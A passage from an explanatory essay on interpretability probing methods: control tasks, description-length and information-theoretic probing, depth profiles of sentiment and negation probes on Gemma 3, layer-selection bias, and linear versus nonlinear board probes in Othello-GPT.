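The control task measures memorising that carries over to new sentences. Training scores are unreliable for a simpler reason, mentioned earlier: with enough dimensions, a linear probe can fit even random labels. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of dividing N points into two classes a linear classifier can reproduce without error. In d dimensions, for boundaries through the origin, the number is

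C(N, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1, k),

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The points must be in general position, which means that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. An intercept b counts as one extra dimension.

The formula follows from adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of N points extends to at least one separable labelling of N + 1 points. It extends to two if some separating boundary passes through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point reduces the dimension by one, so C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and repeating this step gives the sum. For four points in a plane with an intercept, d is 3 and the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give one label to one pair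 of opposite corners and the other label to the remaining pair, as in the "antilearning" example.

When N is at most d, the sum includes every term and equals 2^(N−1), so C(N, d) = 2^N and every labelling is separable. Activations with 4,096 numbers are common in current models. A linear probe on such activations can reproduce any of the 2^400 (about 10^120) possible labellings of 400 prompts in general position. This also follows directly from linear algebra, because the 400 equations w·h = y, one per prompt, have 4,096 unknowns and always have a solution if the activations are linearly independent.

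More data removes this guarantee. At N = 2d, here 8,192 prompts, exactly half of all labellings are separable, and at 10,000 prompts fewer than one in 10^70 are. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was trained on about 950,000 words, each represented by 1,024 numbers, so it could not have fitted an independent random label for every occurrence. It reached 71% on the control task because each word had the same tag every time it appeared.

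### Comparing with an untrained model

An older method keeps the real labels and replaces the trained model with an untrained one. As Hewitt and Liang describe it, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found in 2018 that probes on untrained recurrent networks predicted parts of speech almost as well as probes on trained ones. The probes on trained networks did clearly better only when the probes had less training data. Zhang and Bowman also found that word identity was easiest to predict from the untrained networks, so memorising words could not explain the trained networks' advantage.

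Comparing accuracy alone with this baseline can wrongly suggest that training added nothing about parts of speech. An MLP probe scored 97.1% on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer depend less on word identity and more on something that ELMo learned.

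The baseline also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset every weight of GPT-2, and the accuracy of a linear part-of-speech probe fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. That was still far above the 12.6% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag.

### Counting the bits needed to learn the labels

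Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at 50% and about 0.01 bits at 99%.

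The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes, because neither the sender nor the receiver has a probe yet. Both then train identical probes on those labels, and the sender uses its probe to encode the next labels, up to 0.2% of the total. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in steps that roughly double the data. The description length is the total number of bits sent, and it is shorter when the probe can learn the rule from fewer examples. Another version of the method counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights together with the labels.

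Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Without a probe, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits to encode.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

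At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity was negative. Without context, "love" could be a noun or a verb, whereas the random tags are never ambiguous. Description length was still 75% longer for the random tags. Across ten probe designs, layer 0 accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

The method does not show which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better. The real tags take fewer bits at layer 1 than at layer 2, whereas selectivity is higher at layer 2. Easy access to word identity would also shorten the code at layer 1, so word identity remains a confounder.

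Voita and Titov also compared trained and untrained ELMo models on seven language tasks. The untrained model almost always needed more bits, except on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the version of the method that counts weights gave 56.8 kilobits for the trained model and 54.3 for the untrained one, while the step-by-step version gave 55 and 65.

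### The case for the most accurate probe

All these remedies assume that a powerful probe is a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once R is known. A probe's expected loss on new data, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R), because every error in its probabilities adds to the loss. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. On this view, that is a false dichotomy, because if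 any probe can predict the tags from the activations, the activations contain the information.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the memorised tag for known words and the most common tag for the rest. Researchers who choose probes for high selectivity therefore favour probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing individual words is part of knowing a language.

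They propose to keep the real labels and remove information from the representation instead. They compared the vector that BERT, another language model from 2018, gives a word in its sentence with the word's fastText vector, which is the same in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. Probes reduced it to 0.39 bits with the fastText vector and 0.23 with the BERT vector, so context removed only another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. This supports the suspicion that part-of-speech probes rely mostly on word identity.

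The same experiment reveals a weakness in their position. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its vector determines which word it represents and so contains at least as much information as the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too little data to extract that information. But then even the best available probe partly measures how easy the information is to learn. They acknowledge that "ease of extraction" matters and call for a rigorous definition of it. Without one, their framework can't rank layers, for reasons discussed in the next case.

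Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. They also show that selecting a probe with random labels is equivalent to selecting one with reduced representations, apart from terms that don't affect the choice. The two methods agree closely in experiments, so the disagreement is smaller in practice than in principle.

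Which probe to prefer depends on the claim. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) probed models that forecast numerical data for properties such as how much a short segment varies, using four classes (25% chance accuracy). An MLP probe already reached 91% to 99% at the embedding layer and hardly improved afterwards. Linear probes started at 30% to 42% and gained up to 35 points at the first feed-forward network. The MLP results show that the information was present from the start, and the linear results show where it became linearly decodable. Kim and Kim chose linear probes for their main analysis because these models compute their forecasts with a linear final step. That choice is harder to justify when later parts of the model are non-linear, and in either case a successful probe does not show that the model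 uses the property.

### What a control score measures

Hewitt and Liang wrote that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li and colleagues tested this with a probe that has no separate classifier. They trained a prefix, up to 200 artificial tokens placed before the input, to make a frozen GPT-2 output the tag directly. This prompting probe scored 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random tags. The difference, its selectivity, was 19.8 points, lower than that of an MLP (24.4) or a linear probe (40.8). On a GPT-2 with reset weights, however, the prompting probe scored 13.1% on the real tags and 7.7% on the random ones, barely above guessing the most common tag in each case.

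Li and colleagues conclude that a control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. They are right, and Hewitt and Liang's own layer comparison relies on this, since the same linear probe had a control score of 71% on one ELMo layer and 65% on the other. The model has never encountered the random tags, but it supplies the word identities that the probe needs to memorise them. Li and colleagues' result gives weaker support to the claim that prompting learns little by itself. With the trained GPT-2, the prefix learned arbitrary tags for a large share of words. Its failure on the reset model may only mean that a prefix has little it can use when all the weights are random, an explanation that Li and colleagues themselves consider.

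Some studies use a control that can't measure memorising. Kim and Kim drew a new random label for every token, so nothing the probe memorised in training could help on the test data. They state that this control stays at chance by construction and does not measure probe capacity. Its accuracy was near 25% at every layer, and subtracting it hardly changed the results. The average gain through the first layer was 26.70 points in selectivity and 26.71 in accuracy. Such labels can reveal a leak between training and test data, but selectivity computed from them is just accuracy minus chance.

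### Controls for newer language models

Two papers from November 2026 show how the choice of control affects the result. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measures linear decodability by selectivity. It follows twelve targets through the training of two Pythia language models and gives each word type a random label, as in the original control. Selectivity was negative at all 19 checkpoints for two grammatical targets, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence structure. Both targets depend heavily on context, while the random labels depend only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations. The negative values therefore don't show that the models lack the grammatical information, and selectivity for both targets rose steadily during training.

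The opposite distortion affected targets based on how often words and word sequences occur. Wang and colleagues kept the sequences in the test set out of the training set, so the control probe could not use what it had memorised. Its R², which is zero for a probe that always predicts the mean, was negative. Subtracting this negative score made the selectivity higher than the real probe's score. A paper that reports selectivity should therefore also report the real and control probes' scores, as Wang and colleagues do in an appendix.

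Random labels for word types are useful only when word identity is the likely shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to rule out a different shortcut, position in the model's step-by-step reasoning. They took activations from that reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted which activations would lead to the correct answer. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone.

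One control gives every position a fixed random label, which applies the original idea to positions instead of words. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate but the labels are otherwise random. Probes trained on the shuffled labels reached an AUROC of only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, and the real probe beat this control in all 50 combinations of task and model. Position therefore explains little of the original result. However, the shuffling also breaks the link between each label and its question, so the real probe's remaining advantage could come partly from recognising easy questions. A control that shuffled labels within each question would test this.

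## Two sentiment probes on Gemma 3: at what depth information becomes readable

A depth profile that starts at the embedding layer can show whether the model had to compute the information a probe reads or whether the words of the prompt already contained it. Control tasks don't show this. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained two sets of linear probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. Both sets reached 100% accuracy, but their depth profiles had very different shapes.

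### Plain and negated sentiment

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, giving 27 places to probe when the embedding layer is counted as layer 0. At each one, Leung averaged the activations over the prompt's tokens and fitted a logistic regression. The first target was whether an adjective in a fixed template was positive or negative. Leung used 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts, split equally between the two classes, and no sentiment word from the test set appeared in training. Test accuracy was 100% from layer 0 onward, apart from dips to about 96% to 98% in the deepest layers, or one or two misclassified prompts.

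At layer 0, the probe succeeded on word vectors alone. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so a probe trained on "wonderful" will usually classify "glorious" correctly. Using different words for training and testing prevents the probe from memorising the test words, but it can still rely on their similarity to training words. The result shows that sentiment is linearly decodable, but not where the model computes it.

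For the second target, Leung combined sentiment with negation, using 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" are positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" are negative. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two facts, the adjective's polarity and the presence of "not". A probe that detects only the adjective's polarity is right on every plain prompt and wrong on every negated one, which gives 50%. These are the scores up to layer 8, with the number of correct answers that each implies:

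| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Correct out of 64 | 32 | 38 | 41 | 36 | 47 | 56 | 62 | 63 | 64 |

Accuracy stayed at 100% after layer 8. This is a small study by one author on one model, and the details of the curve are uncertain. The drop at layer 3 is five prompts and could be chance. Layers 6 and 8 differ by two prompts, and their 95% Wilson intervals (89% to 99% and 94% to 100%) overlap. The overall rise from 50% to 100% is far too large to be chance.

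Leung also trained probes on shuffled labels. For negated sentiment, these stayed near chance. For plain sentiment, Leung reports that selectivity (real accuracy minus shuffled-label accuracy) peaked at 0.73 at layer 3. Since real accuracy can't exceed 1, the shuffled-label probe must have scored 27% or less, far below chance. This is probably because the prompts differ mainly in sentiment, so if the random labels happen to run slightly against sentiment, the probe gets most of the test set wrong. The real probe's result stands, but a single shuffle is a noisy baseline, and averaging over many would be better.

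### How a layer makes an XOR readable

A toy version shows what has to happen between layers 0 and 8. Let a be 1 for a positive adjective and 0 for a negative one, and let n be 1 if the prompt contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The prompt is positive when exactly one of a and n is 1. Switching the adjective from negative to positive changes a linear score w₁a + w₂n + b by w₁, with or without "not". But the same switch makes the correct label positive without "not" and negative with it, so no choice of weights gets all four combinations right.

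Some weights get three of the four cases right, for example by calling a prompt positive only if it has a positive adjective and no "not". Logistic regression wouldn't normally find such weights on balanced data, where its best weights are zero. But a linear probe could in principle reach 75% using the adjective's sentiment and the presence of "not" as separate facts, so scores below that level are weak evidence that the model has combined them. Leung's curve first exceeds 75% at layer 5.

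A feed-forward network can compute h = max(0, a + n − 1) with a single unit. This h is 1 only when a and n are both 1, so a + n − 2h equals the label in all four cases, and a linear probe can then read the label.

Before that, attention has to bring the two facts together at one position. In "not wonderful", this can happen at "wonderful" but not at "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found this sequence in two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and intervened on attention to see which steps mattered. Attention first moves a representation of "not" to the negated word. Attention in the middle layers then carries a representation of the whole phrase, such as "not an amphibian", to the position where the model produces its answer. Gemma 3 1B may do something similar,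 but identifying which components are responsible requires causal tests, because a probe curve can't show this.

### Other reasons for a rising curve

A curve can also rise because attention has moved information between tokens, without the model combining anything. Leung's curve for plain sentiment was flat, but it would have risen if the probe had read only the last token and that token had been the same full stop in every prompt. Accuracy would have started at 50%, because the probe would have received the same vector for every prompt, and risen once attention had brought in information from the adjective. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that models do also store sentiment at tokens that carry no emotion themselves.

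The embedding-layer check therefore works only if the pooled vector includes the embeddings of any words that might predict the label. For a last-token probe, the useful baseline is a probe on the average embedding of the whole prompt, or a classifier trained on word counts.

A probe's curve can rise with depth even when the network's weights are random. A random non-linear unit that receives both a and n usually responds to them in a way that isn't a simple sum, so a linear probe may be able to read their XOR from many such units. Leung's controls don't include an untrained copy of Gemma. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models (2026)*, which probes models of brain recordings, shows why that matters. In one model, an intermediate layer scored 0.202 higher than the output, the largest such gap that held up. The same network with random weights produced a similar curve, so the gap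 came from the architecture and not from training.

If every layer has the same penalty, accuracy can also rise because activations grow, as layer 6 of the constructed sweep suggests. It is therefore safer to report AUROC alongside accuracy at each layer.

### More readable without more information

The data-processing inequality means that the activations at all positions, taken together, cannot gain information about the input from one layer to the next. The activation at a single position still can, because attention copies information from other positions.

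In Leung's second experiment, the average embedding of a short template prompt already reveals which words the prompt contains, and those words determine the label, so even that kind of gain wasn't needed. The rise from 50% to 100% therefore happened because the information became more readable.

This is why the framework of Pimentel and colleagues can't rank layers. For complete layers, mutual information can only stay level or fall with depth, so the embedding layer always ranks first or ties for first. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing (2021)* acknowledges that this is unintuitive, because BERT's representations contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence but are much more useful in practice. It proposes a measure of information for a Bayesian agent with limited data. Under this measure, processing can increase information.

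*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion by limiting the predictor instead. It fixes a family V of permitted predictors and defines usable information as the drop in the lowest average loss achievable within V when the predictor receives the activations. In the toy example, if V is the set of linear probes and all four combinations of a and n are equally common, a and n together contain one bit of information about the label. The best linear probe on (a, n) can do no better than give every prompt a probability of 50%, a loss of one bit, so the usable information is zero. Once h is available, a linear probe can bring the loss as close to zero as desired, so the usable information rises to one bit while the total information stays at one bit. A depth profile of linear probes tracks this kind of usable information.

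*Conditional probing (2021)* turns the embedding-layer check into a score. It trains one probe on a baseline joined to the layer being studied and another on the baseline joined to zeros, then subtracts the second probe's result from the first's. With the embeddings as the baseline, no layer could add anything for plain sentiment, because the embeddings alone score 100%. For negated sentiment, layer 8 would add about 50 points.

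### Stating depth as one number

Papers often reduce a depth profile to one layer number, and the number depends heavily on the definition. For Leung's negated prompts, the common choices range from 1 to 8:

| Measure of depth | Plain sentiment | Negated sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| First layer with accuracy above 50% | 0 | 1 |
| First layer significantly above 50% (one-sided 5% test) | 0 | 2 |
| Same test, corrected for 27 layers | 0 | 4 |
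| First layer above 75%, the limit for separate facts | 0 | 5 |
| First layer with the best score | 0 | 8 |
| Expected layer | not meaningful | 4.3 |

The expected layer comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. If Δ_l is the gain in score from layer l − 1 to layer l, then

expected layer = Σ l·Δ_l / Σ Δ_l,

with both sums starting at layer 1. For the negated prompts, the gains are 0.09, 0.05, −0.08, 0.17, 0.15, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.02. They add up to 0.50, the weighted sum is 2.15, and the ratio is 4.3. If every prompt stayed solved once it was solved, this would be the average layer at which the prompts not solved at layer 0 become readable. The negative gain at layer 3 already violates that condition. For plain sentiment there is no gain to average, and the formula divides by zero or by a small negative number.

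The formula is fragile when applied to single-layer probes, as it is here. If accuracy on the negated prompts fell slightly, to 0.98, at layer 26, at the end of the network, the weighted sum would drop by 26 × 0.02 = 0.52 and the expected layer would move from 4.3 to 3.4. The target would then appear to become readable earlier.

Tenney and colleagues avoid most of this problem with cumulative probes. Their probe for layer l receives a learned weighted sum of layers 0 to l, so it can still use information that a later layer discards and combine information spread over several layers. Its score can fall only if the extra layer leads it to overfit, which they saw in the last one or two layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers? (2020)* trains both kinds of probe at every layer of two BERT models, so we can see where the probes differ.

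However, cumulative probes don't establish which layer a target belongs to. In the 24-layer version of BERT, Tenney and colleagues found the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks. But when they trained one probe on all layers together, its weight was concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute this to shallow cues being enough for many examples, while the hard ones need later layers. The expected layer is an average over examples, so it mostly reflects the easy ones. It leaves out examples solved at layer 0, which were 89% of the total for parts of speech.

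Both of their measures put the tasks in the same order: parts of speech, sentence structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) extended the idea to Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models and reported that simpler tasks are readable at shallower layers than complex ones. Leung's experiments suggest treating such rankings with some caution, because a task can look simple either because the concept is simple or because the dataset contains telltale words. When Leung rewrote the prompts, the layer at which sentiment became readable moved from 0 to somewhere between 1 and 8.

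### The bias in reporting the best layer

The size of this bias depends on the number of layers and test items. Suppose that all 27 probes are useless and that their errors are independent. On 64 balanced test prompts, each gets 32 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(64 × 0.25) = 4. The best of the 27 gets just under 40 right on average, or about 62%, which is about two standard deviations above the mean. In roughly a third of such sweeps, at least one useless probe would match the 41 correct answers that Leung found at layer 2. Selecting the best layer could therefore explain a peak accuracy of just over 60%, but not a score of 64 out of 64.

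In a real model, the layers' scores are correlated. Each layer adds to the vector from the one before, and every probe is tested on the same prompts, so the probes tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of layers has scores with correlation ρ, each score's error has a part that all layers share and a part specific to that layer. The shared part doesn't affect which layer scores highest, and the specific part has a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error. With ρ = 0.9, the expected best score falls from about 62% for independent layers to about 54%.

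The measured bias from choosing the best layer on the test data is usually small for language models. *Character Information in Language Models (2026)* chose the layer on two thirds of the data and scored it on the rest. Choosing the layer on the test data instead raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift (2026)* found a bias of at most 0.010. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers (2026)*, scores varied smoothly with depth and the three best layers differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, so choosing the highest-scoring of them could inflate the result only slightly.

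The EEG study found a larger effect. Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average over 36 combinations of model and dataset, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer had seemed better than the output but turned out to be worse. The bias evidently varies too much between fields to assume it is negligible.

Nested cross-validation removes the bias from the score but doesn't make the choice of layer more certain. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) probed the last prompt token of a Qwen3 model to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. In each of 50 random splits of 444 tasks, Di Cicco selected the layer within the training part and tested the probe once on the rest. The average AUROC was 0.881. The selected layer was 30 in 16 splits,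 29 in 13, 33 in 8, and one of five other layers in the remaining splits. The choice varied because all eight candidates had nearly the same cross-validation score (0.873 to 0.878).

Di Cicco interprets the slight decline after layer 30 as a sign that the final layers shift to predicting the next token. The decline is 0.005, smaller than the ±0.008 confidence interval on the final AUROC. Di Cicco also stored only layers 29 to 36, and the highest scores are at the shallow end of that range, so the real peak could be earlier.

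### Plateaus in hallucination probes

The same uncertainty affects claims about where models represent truth. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on four datasets of up to 400 items each. The table gives the best AUROC for linear probes, with the layer in brackets:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
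|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 (13) | 0.904 (16) | 0.915 (19) |
| HaluEval | 0.998 (15) | 0.998 (18) | 0.997 (19) |
| FEVER | 0.955 (17) | 0.960 (14) | 0.921 (20) |
| Synthetic facts | 1.000 (32) | 0.998 (18) | 1.000 (17) |

On the first three datasets, the curves peak at 41% to 56% of the depth in Llama and Mistral and at about 70% in Qwen. They rise, level off and decline slightly near the output. On the synthetic facts, Llama's best layer is the last one, but several late layers score 1.000 or very close to it, and the paper calls the choice among them arbitrary. The result therefore doesn't mean that information about these facts becomes readable only at the end. Similarly, Qwen's best layer on HaluEval is 19 for a linear probe and 25 for a small neural network, although the two AUROCs differ by only 0.001. The paper estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC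 by at most 0.02. Reporting the range of layers that score within a stated distance of the maximum would describe such a curve better than reporting a single best layer.

The high scores show how well the probes detect whether an answer is correct when the dataset supplies it, not when the model generates it. On HaluEval, where each prompt includes a passage with relevant facts, a single first-layer measure of how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention already separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Part of what makes this dataset easy is therefore available long before the layers where the probes peak.

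### Curves with several peaks

A single number describes a curve even less well if the curve has several peaks. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) examined 35 models and seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, using 250 pairs of contrasting texts per concept. Henry divided each curve at its low points, called each segment a concept allocation zone, and found an average of 2.20 zones per concept per model.

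That average depends on what counts as a peak. Henry's method accepts bumps as low as 0.5% of the curve's maximum. In GPT-2-XL, lowering the threshold from 10% to 0.5% raised the number of zones across the seven concepts from seven to ten. The zones also cover every layer by design, so being inside one doesn't make a layer special. Leung's June post cites Henry's first version for the claim that such curves often have several peaks. In the August revision, Henry compared the peaks of 34 curves that had more than one, but none of those curves was for sentiment.

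Henry's curves also don't measure probe accuracy. They plot the distance between the two class means divided by the overall spread within the classes:

S = ‖mean_A − mean_B‖ / √(average total variance within a class).

The spread includes variation in directions that a probe would ignore. Suppose activations have 1,000 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means differ by 6 in one of them. A linear probe would classify 99.9% of inputs correctly, but S would be only 6/√1000, or 0.19. If the next layer shrank the standard deviation of the 999 irrelevant coordinates to 0.1, S would rise to 1.8, but the probe would be no more accurate. Henry acknowledges that S doesn't have to rise and fall with linear separability. Henry also leaves out the embedding layer, which rules out the comparison that separated Leung's two curves.

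The revision withdrew several earlier claims, including that concepts form in a similar order in different models, as Tenney and colleagues' results might suggest. The first version reported a median rank correlation of 0.47 with the average order. The revision found 0.05 for the same seven concepts, although Henry's larger analysis of 17 concepts gives 0.40. None of the revision's seven advance predictions was confirmed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the texts for the seven concepts, so the curves may partly reflect how that model expresses them.

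*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry's companion paper, found that the direction separating the classes changes even while a concept remains readable. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the directions at the start and end of a zone had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, where 1 means identical. Estimation noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97. Two layers with the same probe accuracy can need very different probe weights, so a probe trained at one layer may not work at another.

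Henry also tested whether a direction taken just after a zone, once it has settled, works better than one taken at the zone's peak. The later direction did better in 341 of 493 comparisons, but it also came from a deeper layer. Against control layers at a similar depth, it did better in only 263, which is consistent with chance, so the advantage came from probing deeper rather than from letting the direction settle.

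## Board positions in Othello-GPT: information that a linear probe missed

Linear probes could not read negated sentiment at Gemma's embedding layer, but they could within a few layers. In Othello-GPT, a small model trained on games of Othello, linear probes for disc colour did poorly at every layer. The researchers who built the model concluded that it stored the board in a nonlinear form. A year later, another group changed the labels and showed that a linear probe could then read almost the whole board.

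### A model trained on lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so working out the board from a list of moves means tracking all these changes.

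In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token names one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and the model learns to predict the next token. It never receives the rules, the board or the colours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy, trained without any games that open at C5, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result. Researchers still use the model as a test case, for instance in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of how to detect rule violations.

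To find out whether the model represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. They compared a linear probe with an MLP that had one hidden layer. These are the error rates in percent:

| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, trained network | MLP, untrained network | MLP, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
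| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probe's error rate of 20.4% at its best layer is only slightly better than that of a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc. About 47% of the squares are occupied, so such a probe would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. Empty squares are easy to identify, because a square is occupied if its token has appeared or if it is one of the four in the centre. If all the linear probe's errors were about colour, it would have the wrong colour for about 43% of the discs (20.4/47), compared with 50% for guessing.

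The MLP made far fewer errors, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and the linear probe but changed the labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. On 1,000 held-out games, the linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With black and white as labels, the best results were 75.0% for a linear probe and 98.7% for an MLP probe.

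A single square shows how the two labellings differ. Suppose black opens at C5 and white replies at E6, which flips only the disc at E5. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and 0 if white is. Let m be 1 if the disc at C5 is "mine" and 0 if it is "yours".

| After this move | About to move | t | Colour at C5 | Relative label | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays C5 | White | 0 | Black | Yours | 0 |
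| White plays E6 | Black | 1 | Black | Mine | 1 |

The disc stays black, but its relative label changes because the turn has passed to the other player. If the disc at C5 were white in both rows, m would be 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A disc is therefore white when exactly one of m and t is 1, so its colour is the XOR of the relative label (m) and whose turn it is (t).

No linear probe can read this XOR from m and t alone, however many games it is trained on. For the same reason, no linear probe can read negated sentiment from only the adjective's polarity and the presence of "not".

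A linear probe could still find a disc's colour if the model had combined m and t itself, as Gemma apparently combined those two facts. But combining them would help Othello-GPT little. The rules treat both colours alike, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on whether they are black. Researchers could also recover colour by training one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Within each set t is constant, so colour and relative label carry the same information.

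Nanda and colleagues call the original choice of labels an example of "projecting our preconceptions". They add that it can be unclear what counts as a linear representation. A neuron that stored the square of the distance between two objects would represent distance nonlinearly but would linearly represent squared distance, which Newton's law of gravitation uses.

The paper's layer-by-layer results probably contain a mistake. The paper lists 90.9% accuracy for the "mine" and "yours" probe at the embedding layer, where the activation encodes only the latest move and its place in the sequence. Elsewhere it reports only 76.8% at that layer for the easier task of telling empty squares from occupied ones. The "mine" and "yours" figures are probably shifted by one layer, which would not affect their maximum of 99.6%.

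Later work supports the main finding. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), follow-up studies found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. *MetaOthello* (2026), which trains models on variants of the game, uses "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the labels for its linear probes.

### How much the nonlinear probe computed

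The list of moves determines the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could recover the moves from the activations and compute the board itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about the original MLP result. The same kind of MLP had an error rate of at least 25.4% on an untrained network, which is some evidence against this explanation. It isn't decisive, because the moves may also be harder to recover from an untrained network.

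The 2023 result suggests that the model tracked the flips and computed whether each disc belonged to the player to move. The MLP probe probably then worked out each disc's color by combining this with whose turn it was, an XOR that one hidden layer can compute.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board a classifier could predict without tracking flips. The classifier received a summary of the moves, including whether each square had been played, by which player and how long ago. It had no access to the model and reached about 80% accuracy with either set of labels. On the same positions, the probes on Othello-GPT scored as follows:

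| Probe | Labels | Accuracy | Share of the gap between the classifier and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 74.5% | Below the classifier |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 89.2% | 45% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 98.6% | 92% |

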